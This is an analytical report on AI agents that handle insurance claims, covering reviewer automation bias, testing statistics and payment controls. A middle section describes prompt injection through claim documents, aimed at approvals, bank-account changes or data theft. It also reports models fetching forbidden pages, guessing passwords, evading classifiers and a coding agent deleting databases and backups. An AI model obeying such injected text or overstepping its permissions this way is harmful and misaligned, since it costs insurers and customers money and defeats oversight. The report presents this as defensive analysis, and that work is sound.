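The study is weaker evidence that people add much to the AI. On the paper's rounded figures, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, and students using it did only about one percentage point better. They corrected most of its mistakes, so they must also have rejected a fair number of its correct recommendations. The researchers also found cases of over-reliance, where students followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right.

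*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at which errors people miss. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for a valid figure. An adjuster is similarly more likely to notice that an agent wrote 520 dollars instead of 250 than that it overlooked an exception to an exclusion.

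Half the workers had to enter the correct number whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors, but their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66%). Claims software that allows one-click approval but requires a written explanation for a rejection would probably also lead reviewers to reject less often. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors.

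Professionals can also be swayed by an AI's mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in an image was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their answer. Across 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

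Other evidence suggests that automation bias is less common among experts doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on familiar tasks, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the outcome. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores, found no sign of over-reliance. The first randomised field trial of such scores, with 1,891 cases, showed no effect from them.

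Beck and colleagues' figures may be too pessimistic for adjusters, who have training and accountability that online workers lack. But expertise doesn't make up for a lack of time. The Los Angeles court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on a case, according to Worledge and colleagues. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment that the court had reviewed without AI, six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment, and the court had rejected none of the six on those grounds.

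### What makes reviewers more independent

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the recommendation. For Laura's claim, the screen could show the power company's notice and ask whether the cut was deliberate before revealing the agents' answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which such measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The pathologists also judged first, but still abandoned a correct answer in about 7% of assessments. The method probably helps, but it needs a trial with adjusters before an insurer relies on it.

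An insurer could also hide the recommendation when the system is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding uncertain advice reduced harm overall but led to more missed cases. For an escalated claim, the insurer might therefore show which facts are in doubt without proposing an outcome.

Another common suggestion is to plant errors by adding files with a known wrong recommendation to the queue and checking whether reviewers notice. Beck and colleagues tested one version by making the first three figures either all wrong or all correct, and this had no meaningful effect on how well workers checked the next seven. Planted errors might do more if reviewers learned afterwards what they had missed, but the experiment didn't vary that. They are more clearly useful as a direct way to estimate *r*.

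The evidence is mixed on whether more time per file improves review. Time pressure did not change how often the pathologists showed automation bias, which stayed at about 7%, but it made the resulting errors larger. In Beck and colleagues' statistical model, workers who spent longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check something that could prove the recommendation wrong.

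### Why a summary weakens the review

A summary like the one from Nemo's audit agent saves the reviewer time, but it repeats the system's mistakes. If the power company cut supply as a precaution and the coverage agent misread its notice as a report of storm damage, the summary would read "storm damage, cover applies", and even a careful reviewer who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt it.

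Suppose that four out of five of the agents' errors leave no trace in the summary. A reviewer who reads only the summary can then catch at most 20% of them, and the error rate at which a 20-dollar review is worth its cost rises to 40% for a 250-dollar overpayment. Any plausible error rate is lower than that, so the review would cost the insurer more than it saved.

Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting in the original text cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Some of the studies that *AI Watchdog* reviews found that explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. In five other experiments, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer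 took less effort than solving the task alone.

A link from each finding to the exact sentence in the source is therefore more useful than a longer explanation. Laura's reviewer would see the words "as a precaution" with one click. Worledge and colleagues used such links, but every group that received recommendations also received links, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the links. A link also can't lead to evidence that the agent never found, so the reviewer needs access to the whole file and a reason to open it.

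In an interview with CLM, a US association for claims professionals, a practitioner worried that an adjuster who receives a convincing plan drafted by a model may become detached from the reasoning behind it. The practitioner would allow full automation of simple claims only at "100% reliability". No human review is that reliable either, and the cost formula gives a more realistic standard.

### Telling review from formal approval

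An insurer needs records beyond the reviewer's sign-off to tell whether the reviewer opened the documents or only clicked "approve", because the sign-off looks the same either way. US insurance examiners have also begun asking about human review.

Very short review times are the clearest warning that human review may not be working. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process used simple technology to match codes, not AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that it denied nobody care because it applied after treatment.

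A long review time proves much less than a short one. In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and they took the same time whether or not they judged the figures correctly. Software can also log whether the reviewer opened the policy, the outage record and the customer's messages. If the log shows that a reviewer upheld a refusal based on the outage record without opening that record, the insurer knows the approval was only a formality.

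The override rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because a low rate can mean either that the agents make few errors or that inattentive reviewers miss them. If the agents are wrong on 5% of claims and reviewers catch half of those errors, the override rate is 2.5%. It is also 2.5% if the agents are wrong on 2.5% of claims and reviewers catch every error. A rate of zero over thousands of claims is a reason to suspect that reviewers aren't checking carefully.

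An insurer can estimate *r*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by planting errors in the files they review. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, *r* is probably between about 35% and 65%. The planted errors should include mistakes of interpretation as well as wrong numbers, and wrongful refusals as well as overpayments. The insurer must also keep these files out of the payment system so that no real customer receives a false decision. As another check, a second adjuster can decide a sample of files without seeing the first result.

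Reviewers also need the time and authority to disagree. A target of 40 files an hour leaves 90 seconds for each one. If a manager questions every override but no approvals, reviewers learn to approve.

### Reviewing every payment, or only refusals and samples

An insurer can require a person to approve every decision the agents propose, or have people review only the proposed refusals and a random sample of payments. Allianz's published descriptions of Nemo fit either arrangement. The comparison below uses invented figures for 10,000 food claims of 250 dollars each. The agents propose to pay 9,500 claims, 3% of which should be refused, and to refuse 500, 10% of which should be paid. Each review takes 20 minutes and costs 20 dollars, and reviewers catch half the errors in the claims they review.

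| | Everything | Refusals and 5% of payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files reviewed | 10,000 | 975 |
| Staff time | About 3,330 hours | 325 hours |
| Cost of review | 200,000 dollars | 19,500 dollars |
| Overpayments prevented | About 142, worth 35,600 dollars | About 7, worth 1,800 dollars |
| Wrongful refusals prevented | 25 | 25 |

Reviewing everything costs an extra 180,500 dollars and prevents about 34,000 dollars in additional overpayments, but no additional wrongful refusals. It would save more than it costs if the agents were wrong on more than 16% of payments, so the insurer needs the random sample to estimate how often they are wrong. Reviewers could check the sampled payments after the money is sent, so that those customers don't wait longer than anyone else.

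The cheaper arrangement misses cases where the agents propose to pay too little, for example because they wrongly deduct an excess. Sending every reduced payment to a person would catch these errors, but the person would then have to review nearly every claim on policies with an excess. Instead, code can check whether a deduction matches the excess in the customer's policy, so that a person reviews only the reductions that the excess doesn't explain.

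Having a person approve every payment makes more sense when a system is new and nobody knows its error rate, or after the policy wording changes. It also leaves less time for each file in the week after a storm, which the table doesn't show, because the same few people do all the reviewing. If they have 1,000 hours between them, 10,000 files get six minutes each, not much more than the Los Angeles court's four. The 975 files in the other arrangement could get about an hour each, enough time for a reviewer to read the power company's notice and call the customer before refusing her claim.

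## Manipulated inputs and limits on what the system can do

A reviewer can correct an ordinary mistake in Laura's file. But some files may contain material meant to mislead the agents, and some faults affect thousands of files at once.

AI agents that process claims are exposed to manipulation because most of what they read comes from people who gain if the claim is paid. Laura writes the account of the storm, takes the photographs and chooses which receipts to send. The agents have to read whatever she uploads, and their system can send money. A dishonest claimant also learns the outcome quickly, so they can change the file and try again on another small claim.

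In a prompt injection attack, someone other than an AI system's operator places text or images in the material the system reads to make it follow their instructions. This can work because a language model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's documents as one stream of input and can't reliably distinguish instructions from evidence. The attacker might want an approval, a larger payment, payment to a different bank account or a copy of another customer's file.

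The customer who sends the document may not know about the hidden instruction, which could come from a repairer's invoice. Staff who find one should therefore investigate before refusing the claim. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note, similarly warns insurers that efforts to catch forged photographs can lead them to deny legitimate claims.

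### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. Participants hid instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an agent read during an ordinary task. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such concealment is a particular problem for claims, because a reviewer who relies on the agent's summary would see no sign of the manipulation.

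The paper treats these rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. The competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a claimant would rarely know what tools an insurer's agents have. However, a claimant may get more than one turn, for example when the insurer asks for another document.

Newer models still fail on some attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of those hidden in content the model processed. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports an attack success rate of 3.70% against the model as a browser agent without added safeguards, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Each company used its own attacks, so these figures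 don't show which model is safer.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios, presumably with safeguards on. The attacks' true success rate could still be about 2%. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The success rate for a single attempt to manipulate the model understates the risk from someone who keeps trying. VentureBeat reports that when an older model, Opus 4.6, was tested operating software through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An insurer can reduce this risk by sending a claim to a person after the customer has resubmitted documents two or three times.

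The damage also depends on what a successful attack can achieve. Suppose 100 of 10,000 food claims contain a hidden instruction, and 4% of those instructions work. If each successful instruction can gain at most a 500-dollar payment, the insurer loses at most 2,000 dollars. If the agent can also change bank details or open any customer's file, one success could cost far more. Restricting the agent's powers would then prevent more damage than cutting the success rate from 4% to 1%.

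### What defences achieve and cost

Some defences scan documents for suspicious text or train the model to ignore it. Anthropic reports that, for Opus 4.5, improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks in browser tests from 8.0% to 1.4%. But *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence, found that many defences that stop a fixed set of attacks offer only limited protection against adaptive ones.

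The most effective defence in that benchmark, CaMeL, separates planning from reading. One model writes a program before it sees any outside document. A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and returns values such as a date or an amount. Software tracks where each value came from and checks whether the program may use it for a particular action. In a food claim, a hidden instruction could still make the reading model enter 450 dollars instead of 250. But Laura could get the same result by lying, which the fraud checks and payment limits already have to deal with.

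CaMeL's main drawback is that it leaves many tasks unfinished. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent using CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which screens outside content before the agent processes it, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had only 40 cases. If so, the two defences differed by only two successful attacks.

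Protection also takes time and computing power. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, partly because CaMeL's programs are long. *CapLite* (2026) reports that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks in tests on 15 small models. The paper's own design let through none and completed as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost, but it still completed only about 29% of tasks while under attack.

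The drop in completion rates would probably be smaller for food claims. A general-purpose agent has to plan a new program for every request, but the steps in a food claim hardly vary. Programmers can write and test them once and use the language model only for reading.

A system with several agents also has to control the messages between them. If a document manipulates Nemo's coverage agent, the payout agent may act on the false finding without reading the document. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to restrict these messages as well as protect each agent separately. One reason to restrict them comes from Anthropic's system card, which says internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims to users without verifying them.

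### Faults that repeat across a storm

A system can make the same mistake thousands of times without any attack. Suppose an insurer adds an excess of 100 Australian dollars to its food cover, but the system still loads the previous year's policy. A storm cuts the power, and 5,000 customers claim an average of 250 dollars each for spoiled food. The system pays the full amount instead of an average of 150 dollars, so the insurer overpays by 500,000 dollars. No single file looks alarming, because the outage is real, the food is plausible and the payment matches the policy on the reviewer's screen.

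A fault can also make the system underpay customers. If it deducts a 100-dollar excess that the insurer has abolished, 5,000 customers lose a total of 500,000 dollars, and few will dispute a loss of 100 dollars.

A faulty weather feed can affect just as many claims. If the feed stops updating but keeps returning its last reading, the system may find a storm for every claim that evening, or for none. The system should mark the event as "not established" if the reading is too old.

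A payment can go out twice when the bank's confirmation arrives late and the system assumes the first instruction failed. Giving each payment a unique reference prevents this if the payment service rejects any second instruction with the same reference. Ordinary code should create the reference from the claim number, because an agent that restarts the task might invent a new one. Any further payment on the same claim, such as one for food that Laura forgot to list, should then need a person's approval.

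Exposing one customer's data to another is hard to undo. An agent that searches by name could open the file of a different customer with the same name and quote that person's address in a letter. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li imagines an adjuster's agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. The insurer can prevent some of these errors by having the database return only records linked to the current claim, whatever the agent requests.

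### Incidents on the public record

No insurer or regulator appears to have published a confirmed case of prompt injection in a claims system, or of an AI agent repeating an error across claims from the same storm. The lack of published cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary payment and an insurer that discovers an attack has little reason to announce it.

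The closest public record concerns software faults at Lemonade. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025) covers January 2021 to September 2022. Examiners found that a time-zone bug had shifted the start, renewal and expiry dates of car policies by up to a day, and they recorded it in all 116 files in the sample. Such a bug could change the outcome of a claim for a loss on the first or last day of cover. Pricing errors also affected every file in several samples.

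The examiners criticised Lemonade's handling of 35 of 109 paid pet claims. They found that it had not investigated these claims thoroughly, and had overpaid, underpaid or failed to address everything on the invoice. They didn't attribute any of this to AI, so their report is evidence of how widely a software fault can spread, but not of how often AI agents fail.

### Controls and what they stop

Each of these controls stops some attacks or faults but leaves others, so an insurer needs several of them.

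| Control | What it stops | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents treated as data | Hidden instructions that would start a payment or open a file | False statements in the documents |
| Separate permissions for reading and paying | A manipulated reading agent that tries to send money | A wrong finding that leads to a payment |
| Verified payees | Payments to a stranger's account | Fraud by the policyholder |
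| Limit per claim | One very large payment | Many payments just below the limit |
| Limit per event | Unlimited losses after one storm | Losses up to the limit |
| Halt when payments depart from forecast | A fault that shifts many payments | Small or rare errors |
| Reversible steps | Lasting damage from errors found in time | Errors found too late, and disclosed data |
| Manual fallback | A complete stop in claims handling | Longer waits |

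Anthropic's system card shows why the insurer has to enforce these limits in software the agents can't change, not just through instructions. A near-final version of Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command its instructions had forbidden, and an earlier version guessed common passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service. Such behaviour was rare, and Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

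Broad permissions make a rare failure much more damaging. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes a coding agent at PocketOS Software that deleted live databases and their backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent used an access token with too many permissions, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. A claims agent that only needs to read policy records should not be able to delete them, and no agent should have access to the backups.

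Payments are safest when a separate service makes them, taking the amount from the calculation code and the account from the policy record. If a policyholder wants the money in a different account, someone should call them on the number already on file, because an attacker could have supplied the number in the claim.

Code can check many payment rules. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' recorded actions against rules, including approved payees, a cap per payment and limits on cumulative amounts and repeated calls. Across three benchmarks, it detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. When the agents' software recorded authorisations and security-relevant actions as structured data, detection rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. An insurer should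 therefore record the claim number, payee, amount and approval in fixed fields, and check them before paying.

### When to halt, and what happens next

A halt works only if it is triggered by the right measure. In the example with the missing excess, the insurer expects 5,000 payments averaging 150 dollars, or 750,000 dollars in total. If it halts the faulty system only when total payments reach 900,000 dollars, the system will already have made 3,600 payments and overpaid by 360,000 dollars.

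Checking the average payment exposes the fault much sooner. If payments have a standard deviation of 100 dollars, the average of 50 payments should normally be within about 30 dollars of the forecast. The fault raises the average by 100 dollars, so the insurer can stop after 50 payments, when it has overpaid by only 5,000 dollars. This check also doesn't require a forecast of how many people will claim, which is hard to predict just after a storm. The insurer should also stop when the average is unusually low or refusals are unusually common, so that the check protects claimants too.

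Some halts in payments will be false alarms, for instance when a long outage spoils more food than usual. A person can check a few files and restart the payments. If the system also holds each payment for an hour, staff can cancel faulty ones before the money moves. A customer would hardly notice the delay, since the process takes several hours anyway. When a fault has caused wrongful refusals, the insurer can reopen those claims and reverse the refusals without waiting for customers to complain.

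During a longer halt, people have to process the claims. At 20 minutes each, 5,000 claims would take about 1,670 hours. Twenty people working eight hours a day would need slightly more than the ten business days that the Australian code allows for a decision. The insurer could halt automated processing only for the policies affected by the fault, or use a simple rule-based program for the clearest claims. A claims manager should be able to cut off the payment service at any hour without waiting for a developer.

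### Claims filed by customers' AI agents

Customers can also use AI agents. Playbooks' *claim skill*, an add-on for the open-source agent OpenClaw, helps people file, negotiate and dispute insurance claims. Insurance Business' *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026) reports that insurers already have to deal with such agents, but no one has published a reliable count of the claims they file.

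The insurer has to know what, if anything, Laura authorised the agent to do. Permission to report a loss doesn't necessarily include permission to accept a settlement or change a bank account. In *Personal AI Agents*, a paper from IBM's consulting business, Paul, Chorev and colleagues (2026) expect disputes over such authority and warn that a hijacked agent could file fraudulent claims. They recommend a secure, auditable record of what the customer has delegated. Laura could create one by logging in to her insurance account and choosing which actions the agent may take and until when.

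The agent's statements may also be wrong. If it has no list of the spoiled food, it might make up the contents of a typical freezer, and Laura might not check. Li argues that the law treats AI agents as tools and attributes their actions to their owners, so Laura could be responsible for a false claim she never meant to make. The insurer should show her the list and the total and ask her to confirm both. The insurer's system must also treat the agent's messages as untrusted documents, because they could contain hidden instructions.

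Agents could greatly increase the number of claims and disputes because they make each one almost effortless. In the Australian inquiry into denied home claims, about a quarter of denials led to complaints. If agents raised that share to three quarters, an insurer that denied 500 claims would have to handle 375 complaints instead of 125. Some of the extra complaints would be justified. Li cites a report that an insurer reopened an investigation after an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute. His source is a company blog, and he says it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done.

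## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

An insurer should find the agents' faults before its customers do. It can test in five stages, starting with old claims, where mistakes won't affect customers, and ending with most of its live claims. It should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. The conditions in this table are illustrative.

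| Stage | What the insurer does | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | Runs the system on closed claims | Experts find error rates below set limits for payments and for refusals |
| Paired claims | Changes one fact in a claim and compares the results | The outcome changes when it should, and only then |
| Shadow mode | Runs the system on live claims without using its output | The same limits hold across several storms |
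| Limited launch | Lets the system handle about 50 claims a day, with a person reviewing every decision | No fault affects many claims, and reviewers catch enough planted errors |
| Wider use | Raises the daily number, then stops reviewing most payments | Audits stay within the limits at each new level |

In a replay, the agents should have access only to what the insurer knew on the day of the decision. A closed file also contains the payment letter and perhaps a corrected outage record, and agents that read these later documents will look more accurate than they are.

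Paired claims test a skill that the models in *InsClaimBench* often lacked. The insurer can write pairs that fall on either side of a limit in its own rules, such as a power cut of 3 hours 50 minutes and another of 4 hours 10 minutes. Some pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, like the customer's name, so that any change in the outcome is an error.

A fact can also change while a claim is in progress. In *EnvOS* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate software, the policy record changed before the agent approved a simulated insurance claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview failed all ten cases. When the screen showed the current record again just before approval, the model passed five, too few for the researchers to consider the improvement established. It is safer to have ordinary code reread the policy record immediately before payment.

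Shadow mode tests the agents under conditions that a replay leaves out, such as an outage record that is still incomplete when the claim arrives. The adjusters who decide these claims must not see the agents' output, or their decisions will no longer be an independent comparison. Shadow mode can't test a conversation, though. If the agents produce a question asking Laura when her power came back, nobody sends it, so the test can't show how they would have used her answer.

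*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for deciding whether an agent is ready for use, describes the same limit. The insurer can use saved runs to compare rules for reviewing finished work, but not rules that have a person step in midway, because stepping in changes what the agent does next. Those rules can be tested only in a simulation or on live claims, which is one reason to start with a few dozen claims a day.

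### Why past decisions are a poor answer key

Comparing the agents' decisions with the adjusters' original ones is an obvious but imperfect way to score a replay, because the old files contain mistakes, including wrongful refusals that nobody contested. If an insurer used to pay small claims without checking them, its files also include thousands of payments that nobody assessed.

If the adjusters were wrong on 4% of old claims and the agents are wrong on 3%, independently, the two will disagree on about 6.8% of claims. A test that counts every disagreement as an agent error will therefore more than double the agents' apparent error rate. Agents that had learned to copy the adjusters, including any overuse of the wear and tear exclusion, would show no errors on the same test despite being wrong on 4% of claims.

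Double-blind review gives a better answer key. Two experts each decide the claim without seeing the other's answer, the original decision or the agents' output, and a third expert settles any disagreement. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* used a similar procedure. Two pharmacists scored an AI's output on 20 invented claims, and a third reviewer, who couldn't see their scores, settled the differences of two or more points on a five-point scale. There were 38 such differences in 200 pairs of scores, and about 60% of them were over borderline cases, such as whether an injury was moderate or major.

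Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers after correcting for chance, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pharmacists reached 0.53. In *InsClaimBench*, two pairs of claims experts answered true-or-false questions and reached 0.822 and 0.805. The pairs still disagreed on nearly 9% of answers, and in 332 of the first pair's 458 disagreements, the same expert had answered "true". This pattern suggests that the experts read some rules differently, and an insurer should settle how to read those rules before it grades the agents.

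Expert time is expensive. The benchmark's researchers paid their experts the equivalent of 35 days' regular pay to review about a tenth of the claim families. An insurer can save money by sending experts only two groups of claims, namely every claim on which the agents and adjusters disagreed and a random sample of those on which they agreed. The sample is needed because the agents and adjusters may have made the same mistake.

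### How many claims a test needs

If the experts find no errors in 300 independent claims, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of claims gives the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence.

An agent with an error rate of 1% would still make about 50 wrong decisions in a storm that brings 5,000 claims. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, or five wrong decisions in such a storm, the insurer would need the agent to process about 3,000 claims without an error.

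A test can also allow a few errors if it is larger.

| Errors found | Independent claims needed to show a rate below 1% |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The insurer has to choose the row of the table before testing starts. If it finds an error in 300 claims and keeps adding claims until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A larger test is also less likely to fail a good system. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail the 300-claim test, which allows no errors, about a quarter of the time.

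The experts' own mistakes matter at this level of precision. The experts in *InsClaimBench* made the right decision on about 97% of claims, so a single, equally accurate reviewer would mark about ten of 300 correct decisions as errors. A second expert therefore has to check every apparent error before it is counted.

A random sample also contains too few refusals. If the system refuses 5% of claims, a sample of 300 will include about 15 refusals, and even if all 15 are correct, up to 18% of all the system's refusals could still be wrong. The insurer should oversample refusals, for example by checking 300 payments and 300 refusals. A random sample would need about 6,000 claims to include that many refusals.

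If an audit oversamples refusals, the insurer has to reweight the results to get an overall error rate. Suppose the experts find six errors in 300 payments (2%) and 30 in 300 refusals (10%). Pooling the two samples gives 6%, but 95% of the system's decisions are payments, so the overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10%, or 2.4%. The insurer should report the 10% error rate for refusals separately, because the overall rate doesn't show it.

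### Claims from the same storm

This arithmetic assumes that errors on different claims are independent. But one faulty weather feed or outdated policy wording can cause errors on hundreds of claims from the same storm.

In the extreme case, a fault affects either every claim in a storm or none, so 300 correct decisions from one storm count as a single observation. Even after ten storms without a fault, the true share of storms with a fault could be as high as 26%. The insurer would need 59 fault-free storms to show that this share is below about 5%.

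Real errors probably fall in between. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims from each storm and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same storm. With 300 claims from ten storms and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 300 claims give about as much information as 77 independent ones. Finding no errors would put the error rate below about 4%, rather than below the 1% that 300 independent claims would give. The 0.1 is a guess, since nobody has published a figure for food claims.

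If an agent's error rate averages 1% across 100 storms of 5,000 claims each, it could make 50 wrong decisions in every storm, or 5,000 in one storm and none in the other 99. An insurer with a small archive should therefore draw its test claims from many outages in different places, rather than take more from the largest storm.

Paired claims and repeated runs aren't independent either. Chatrath and colleagues count repeated runs of a case as one case and group related cases in their calculations. By that standard, the 3,780 claims in *InsClaimBench* amount to closer to 375 independent cases, the number of original claims behind them.

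### Deciding when to widen

Chatrath and colleagues divide the test cases in two. An insurer using their method would use one half to choose its payment limit and escalation rules, then freeze them and test them on the other half. The system passes only if the lower end of the confidence range meets the target. With a target of 99%, 298 correct decisions out of 300 would not be enough, because the true rate of correct decisions could be as low as about 97.9%. After a failure, the insurer can't adjust the rules and try again on the same claims.

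The accuracy target applies to the agents and the human reviewers together. In a study of 750 medical audit cases, GPT-5.4 alone was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 alone was 72.5% accurate. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's errors were easier to identify from its confidence scores. A 76% target would be far too low for claims, and the study assumed the reviewers' performance rather than measuring it.

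An insurer can calculate how accurate its reviewers need to be. Suppose the system settles 90% of claims alone and gets 99.5% of those right. To reach 99% overall, reviewers must get at least 94.5% of the remaining claims right. If tests with planted errors show that they do worse, the insurer should improve the review or let the system settle fewer claims alone before raising the daily number of claims.

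### What to monitor after launch

Once the system is live, the insurer no longer has an adjuster's independent decision on every claim, so it has to combine audits with indirect signs of trouble.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random audit of payments | Overpayments and unnoticed underpayments | Rare faults |
| Random audit of refusals | Wrongful refusals, with or without a complaint | Customers who gave up before a decision |
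| Reopened claims | Decisions that new evidence changed | Customers who sent nothing more |
| Successful complaints | Mistakes and poor service | Customers who didn't complain |
| Abandoned claims | Confusing questions or excessive requests for documents | Why a particular customer stopped |
| Override rate | A change in how often reviewers disagree with the agents | Errors that both make |
| Average payment | Faults in the excess, the limit or food prices | Errors that cancel out |

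Monthly audits can use small samples. If 5% of refusals are wrong, a random sample of 59 refusals has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refusal.

An audit that covers only payments and refusals misses abandoned claims, which can be numerous. *Home and travel claims handling arrangements* (2025), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises insurers' treatment of customers, covers 15 home insurers that received 118,890 storm claims in 2024. The insurers paid 32% of these claims and rejected 49%, and customers did not continue with the other 19%, or about 22,600 claims. The regulator found that most of the unsuccessful claims failed for valid reasons under the policy terms. An insurer can call a random sample of the customers who abandoned their claims and ask why they stopped.

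Monitoring also needs limits that trigger action. Of the 23 home and travel insurers in the review, 12 had weaknesses in how they set these limits. Some had set no limits for certain measures, and others had copied industry benchmarks without checking that they suited their own policies. The FCA also found cases where figures for whole products hid problems. For example, if food claims make up 1,000 of an insurer's 20,000 home claims and the refusal rate for food claims rises from 5% to 15%, the rate for all home claims rises by only half a percentage point.

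One insurer in the review lowered the wind speed that a claim had to meet after looking at its figures on storm rejections and the possibility that the data was inaccurate.

### Re-testing after a change

A test result applies only to the system the insurer tested. A new model, a reworded instruction, a different weather data supplier or a new policy wording can introduce errors that the old system didn't make. The insurer should therefore keep the model version fixed and re-test before accepting an update.

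An insurer can rerun old test claims to check that a known fault hasn't returned. It needs fresh claims to measure a new error rate, because the developers have already corrected the system's mistakes on the old ones.

An insurer can compare two versions of an agent by running both on the same recent claims. If they agree on 4,900 out of 5,000, experts need to examine only the other 100 to see which version is better, though this won't show how often both are wrong. When policy wording changes, the old answers may no longer be right. If an insurer abolishes its excess on 1 March, experts have to recalculate the payments, and the test should include losses from before and after that date.

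### Comparing groups of customers

An insurer should also check whether the system treats some groups of customers worse in refusals, escalations, document requests and waiting times. Insurers often don't have data on their customers' race, which makes racial differences difficult to check.

US analysts often infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group, the method takes the probability that someone with the customer's surname belongs to the group and multiplies it by the share of that group who live in the customer's area. It then scales the results so they add up to 100%. For example, it might estimate that a customer is 70% likely to be Black, 25% white and 5% something else. A later version also uses first names.

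*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) checked the later version on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Of the voters that version labelled Black, 74% were Black. But it labelled only 65% of Black voters correctly and labelled 32% of them as white.

Such errors can hide a real difference. Suppose an insurer refuses 8% of claims from Black customers and 4% from white customers. With the North Carolina error pattern, and leaving out other groups, the measured rates would be 7.1% and 4.4%, so the gap would shrink from 4 percentage points to 2.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap, the insurer would need about 1,200 claims from each group instead of 550.

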